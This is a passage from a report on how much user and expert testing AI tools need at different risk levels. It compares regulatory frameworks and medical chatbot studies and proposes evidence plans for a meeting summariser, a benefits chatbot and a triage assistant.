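Hall and Atherton are more explicit about which tests to use at each level. They suggest model testing alone for low-risk systems, model testing and red-teaming for medium-risk ones, and both of these plus structured experiments and human feedback for high-risk ones. Their reason is that software can do much of the testing of low-risk systems, which leaves people free to examine the riskier ones. The matrix has five risk levels and the testing plan has only three, so an organisation has to decide how to match them.

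The plan postpones most testing of explanations until the highest risk level. Hall and Atherton list dozens of benchmarks for low-risk systems but none under explainability, and acknowledge that few model tests seem to address it. At medium risk, they add prompts that overload the model's logic to expose decisions it can't explain. They reserve interface studies, user surveys and feedback from the people affected for high-risk systems, along with field tests, which could examine over-reliance. A low-risk chatbot could pass without anyone observing a user read its answers, although the scheme allows teams to do more.

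### The requirements side by side

| Regime | Risk level | Evidence required or recommended | Role of user and expert testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, law | High | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, instructions for deployers, human oversight; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Helps to choose metrics and to test instructions and oversight; can meet a threshold only with enough people or rated answers |
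| EU AI Act, law | Limited | Notice that people are dealing with AI; since August 2026 | Can check whether people notice and understand it |
| FDA human factors guidance | Devices with critical tasks | Validation with the finished design, alongside evidence of performance | Central, with at least 15 people per user group and an analysis of each use error |
| NIST profile, voluntary | No fixed levels | A mix of methods that the organisation chooses | Small studies guide early design; large field tests can estimate likelihood |
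| British framework, voluntary | In proportion to risk | A selection from nine modules | Expert review and comprehension checks for explanations; user acceptance testing before release |
| California, required of state agencies | Low | First part of the form | Expert validation can qualify some uses for this level |
| California, required of state agencies | Moderate and high | Both parts of the form, including human verification of output | Expert approval and user testing are suggested safeguards |
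| Hall and Atherton, voluntary | Low | Model testing | None required |
| Hall and Atherton, voluntary | Medium | Model testing and red-teaming | Experts or users can take part in the red-teaming |
| Hall and Atherton, voluntary | High | Model testing, red-teaming, structured experiments and human feedback | User surveys, interface studies and field tests |

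## Which risk levels qualitative evaluation can cover

Most rules and frameworks leave teams to decide how much testing with people each risk level needs. Evaluators take roughly three positions on how much is needed.

One position is that qualitative evaluation is enough for low-risk tools but not for high-risk ones. If an AI meeting summary gives the wrong date, someone will probably notice and quickly correct it. A few sessions can show whether the tool is useful and where it confuses people, and any problems they miss will do little damage. But if a tool that tells people whether to call an ambulance makes a fatal mistake in one conversation in 1,000, a dozen sessions would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Asking participants whether they trust the tool wouldn't help much, since stated trust poorly predicts what people do.

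Others would test low-risk tools automatically and save scarce human testing for high-risk ones. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that higher-risk applications should require more expensive evaluations, while cheap automated ones might be enough for low-risk applications. Ho was talking about cost in general, but testing with people is usually expensive. Hall and Atherton's scheme follows much the same logic.

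The remaining position is that high-risk tools need qualitative evaluation, because only watching real users shows how harm arises, but that it is never sufficient. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even good evaluations of a model can't prevent harm on their own, and that the expertise to prevent it often lies outside the companies that build models. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University described a loop in which observation and interviews help researchers decide what to measure, and larger measurements then test whether the local findings hold.

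### Is it enough, or is it worth the cost?

| Position | Low-risk tools | High-risk tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative evaluation suits low risk | It is enough | It isn't enough |
| Human testing is too scarce to spend on low risk | Automated tests are enough | Human testing is worth the cost |
| Qualitative evaluation is necessary at high risk | No claim | It is necessary but isn't enough |

The statements about high-risk tools are compatible. A team can believe that twelve sessions won't prove a triage tool safe, but also that the sessions are worth paying for and that it shouldn't release the tool without them. The statements conflict only if someone treats "not enough" as a reason to skip the sessions.

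Researchers disagree about whether a team may release a low-risk tool without watching anyone use it. Ho argues that testing time is limited, so testing a grammar checker takes time away from testing a triage tool. This makes sense for a regulator or a large company that has to divide its testers among many tools. The argument is weaker for a team with one tool, which only has to decide whether a few sessions are worth running.

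### Good models, poor results with users

The Oxford trial of medical chatbots is the best evidence that high-risk tools need testing with people. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what they would do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

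| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answered alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Participants gave the models too little information, which reduced the models' accuracy, and then failed to pick out much of what the models got right. The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

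To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also the Australian emergency number. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a detail that doctors would have asked about. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

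Tests without human participants didn't predict these results. The models usually passed on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its results for a scenario were unrelated to how well people did on it.

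The failures in this trial were common, so a small qualitative test would probably have revealed them. If about half of users leave out something important at first, five sessions have a 97% chance of including at least one who does. Small samples can miss rare failures, but they are still worth using because they catch frequent ones. A few sessions couldn't have shown that people did as well or better without a chatbot. The randomised comparison showed this, and reading the conversations helped to explain it.

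The researchers paid participants only £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more. Automated testing can also be costly. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one large set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, although testing a single tool would cost much less.

The trial has two main limits: participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, so they felt no pain or fear, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* gives some reason for optimism, although preparing for a doctor's appointment is a much safer task than deciding whether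 to make one. In that later experiment, 802 US adults used either a chatbot that led them through structured preparation or a control chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions, and the structured version helped more. This fits the Oxford findings, because a chatbot that asks for missing details depends less on what the user thinks to mention.

### What tests without users can find

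Tests that involve no users can also show how harm arises. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found serious failures in OpenAI's health chatbot. They wrote 60 medical cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. In one case, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results.

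The chatbot also advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. This figure is less certain than it looks, because the 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 failures were in asthma cases.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the original versions of the same cases. On the four emergency cases, the models gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which made them choose one of four letters. With a patient-style message, the share was 50% when they answered in their own words and 21% when they answered with a letter. In every free-text response counted as a failure, the model recommended seeing someone the same day. In 60% of the free-text answers, the need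 for emergency care depended on something the patient had to check or report.

A grader can't tell whether an answer like "Go to hospital if your inhaler doesn't help" is safe, because it works only if the patient tries the inhaler, judges the result correctly and then goes. Experts can identify dangerous answers without involving patients, but they need to watch patients to learn what happens after an answer like this one.

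Expert reading of a few cases can also be too reassuring. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two critical care doctors rated a triage tool's questions, advice and summaries for 40 cases, giving an average score of 5.75 out of 6. The researchers then ran the tool on 10,030 hospital records. It assigned a lower urgency level than nurses had in 13% of cases, and in 67% of the cases in the most urgent category, though almost always by only one level.

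The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, because the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs. The doctors were also judging more than urgency. But the 40 cases included only five from the most urgent category, so a high average was weak evidence about the patients in most danger. This supports the view that a small qualitative test isn't enough for a high-risk tool.

### The case for field testing

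In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks measure what a system produces but not what people do with it, or how their behaviour changes as they get used to it. They propose field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a tool repeatedly over days or weeks. Their tests would take place in a protected environment, which makes them more controlled than a limited public release. Researchers would randomly assign people to conditions, log what they do, and ask about their experiences and what they did next. Annotators would then record what happened in the conversations instead of only marking answers right or wrong. Red-teaming would help find failures, and field tests would show how often they occur in ordinary use.

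A problem that affects one user in 300 has a 4% chance of appearing among 12 participants, but a 96% chance among 1,000. Repeated sessions can also reveal whether people check the tool's output less over time, which a one-hour session can't.

*Reality Check* is a position paper and doesn't report a field test of its own. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that contextual research has a reputation for being slow and expensive, and that field tests need infrastructure to host participants safely. Participants also have less at stake in a protected environment.

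Some harms will appear only after release. Weidinger and colleagues compare AI tools with medicines, whose unexpected side effects and unapproved uses are almost impossible to foresee. For example, reports to a US database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Even after a field test, then, people still need a way to report harm later.

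### How long a low-risk tool stays low-risk

A tool is low-risk if its errors are visible, reversible and do little harm. Its risk level can change after release as more people use it, or as users find other purposes for it or stop checking its output.

Suppose one meeting summary in 100 contains a mistake that takes five minutes to correct. An office with 200 meetings a week loses ten minutes a week. Users of a service that writes ten million summaries a day lose about 8,300 hours a day, but each mistake still takes only five minutes to correct, and the benefits grow with use as well. Scale alone doesn't turn a minor error into a serious one. It matters more for rare severe errors, which a small test will miss. If one summary in a million led to someone's unfair dismissal, this would happen ten times a day among users of the larger service.

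Social work in Britain shows how a tool can move into riskier uses. Companies market AI transcription for administrative tasks such as note-taking, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. But the charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use it in social care to record conversations with people in care and decisions about them. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* describes interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, with 39 social workers who had used AI, from 17 authorities. Almost all said the tools brought meaningful benefits, but in some cases false warnings of suicidal thoughts had appeared in official records.

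The people harmed by such an error don't use the tool and may never see the record. The authorities had mostly evaluated efficiency, not the effects on people in care. If asked, social workers would probably have said they liked the tool, and an average accuracy score could have hidden a few dangerous sentences. The interviews revealed the problem, but they can't show how often it happens. In *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute warns of potentially serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

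Review tends to be most careful when a tool is new. Suppose 4 notes in 100 contain a serious error, and a social worker catches 90% of them in the first month but only 50% a year later. The number of these notes the social worker misses rises from 0.4 to 2 in every 100, although the tool hasn't changed.

Relying on automated tests alone can also lead a team to choose the wrong version of a tool. Heerschap and colleagues compared their triage tool with a more rule-based one, which scored higher on a standard readability formula (87 against 73). But the doctors and two lay raters found the rule-based tool's output less clear, although they weren't typical patients.

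Qualitative evaluation may still be enough at low risk, since a transcription tool used in child protection was arguably never low-risk. But a team has to know how people will use a tool before it can assign a risk level, and watching them use it is one of the best ways to find out. A few sessions observing users are therefore worthwhile even for a tool that looks harmless. Automated tests complement these sessions because they are cheap and fast enough to repeat after small changes, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said at the National Academies workshop.

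### Three tools compared

The same five questions have very different answers for a summariser of internal meetings, the city's benefits chatbot, and a triage assistant that tells patients how urgently they need care. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* reports 116,890 completed sessions on one tool of the last kind, a public symptom checker, in 28 weeks of 2025.

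| Question | Meeting summariser | Benefits chatbot | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe could an error be? | Someone does the wrong task | A claimant loses money or a home | A patient dies at home |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Usually, within days | Sometimes, through a late claim or an appeal | Often not |
| Can the user check the answer? | Yes, if they were at the meeting | They can check a figure, but will rarely notice a missing condition | Hardly, without medical knowledge |
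| What is the scale? | Thousands of summaries a year in one office | 100,000 questions a year in one city | Over 100,000 sessions in half a year |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the people at the meeting | Claimants | Patients |

The amounts of evidence below are judgements, and a team could defend somewhat different ones.

### Releasing the meeting summariser

BJGP Life's *AI in primary care* argues that language models currently work best as secretaries and assistants, and that they aren't ready to be a patient's first point of contact. When a model acts as a secretary in ordinary meetings, its mistakes are easy to correct, so mainly qualitative evidence is enough to evaluate it.

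The team could ask one attendee from each of 30 recorded meetings to list the decisions and tasks before reading the summary. Even if no summary contains an error that would have caused real trouble, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 10%. That is tolerable only because attendees can correct the mistakes. The team should also watch five or six people use the summaries, including some who missed the meeting and have nothing to compare them with. After each update, the team can rerun the tool on the saved recordings and check automatically whether the listed decisions still appear.

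The release should exclude disciplinary meetings, medical appointments and anything else that creates a record about a person. After three months, the team should check whether people still read the summaries before sending them on, and what they use them for. If a manager has used a summary in a disciplinary case, the original evidence no longer covers how the tool is used.

### Releasing the benefits chatbot

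Because a claimant who believes a wrong answer can lose a lot, the city needs both qualitative evidence and measured rates.

The city should start with sessions for each main group of claimants, including some with planted errors, and fix the problems it finds. Advisers should then rate a random sample of answers to real questions against a threshold the city has set in advance. They also need to rate a separate set of answers about evictions, deadlines and repayments, where errors do the most harm. If 300 independent answers in that set contain no harmful error, the true rate is probably below 1%. Rating those 300 answers at six minutes each takes an adviser 30 hours.

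If claimants ask 5,000 such questions a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 50 harmful answers. It would be safer for the chatbot to answer these questions with a phone number and fixed text that an adviser has written.

The Oxford trial is also a reason to compare the chatbot with what claimants use now. The city could randomly assign people to the chatbot or to its existing website and phone line, and count how many in each group work out what to do next. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from 60% takes about 350 people in each group. A gradual release is reasonable if the chatbot does at least as well, few people accept the planted errors, and the ratings meet the threshold. Advisers should keep reading a random sample of conversations after the release.

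### Releasing the triage assistant

No amount of qualitative evidence is enough to release a triage assistant that works without a clinician. The team first needs a large test on real cases that include many emergencies. Showing that the tool misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent emergencies without a miss. Doctors should read every case in which the tool gives advice that isn't urgent enough, because those cases may share a cause.

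Sessions with patients come next, and they have to include people who are ill, worried or not used to typing. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the simulated patient that talked to the main tool expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies. Real patients would probably do so far more often. After fixing the problems found in these sessions, the team needs a randomised controlled trial, and then a supervised study that follows patients for weeks.

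That study has to record what patients do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice on symptoms relies largely on their stated intentions. Release would be justified if patients who use the assistant miss no more emergencies than those who use the existing service, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a serious increase.

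*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a careful early stage of evaluation. The chatbot, AMIE, had already talked to actors playing patients. The researchers tried it with ten real patients at a Boston clinic, then stopped recruiting until they had reviewed all the data. In total, 100 patients completed a conversation before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. The researchers also interviewed patients and doctors, and checked medical records eight weeks later.

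No doctor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. But even if the conversations were a random sample, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as 3%. The clinic had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study doesn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. The researchers also switched to a faster model halfway through, so there are only about 50 conversations with each model.

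If a team plans to release an assistant with less of this testing because a doctor will check its advice, it needs evidence that doctors have time to do so. In the same study, doctors received AMIE's summary before the appointment, but 16 of the 60 who answered the survey question hadn't had a chance to read it.
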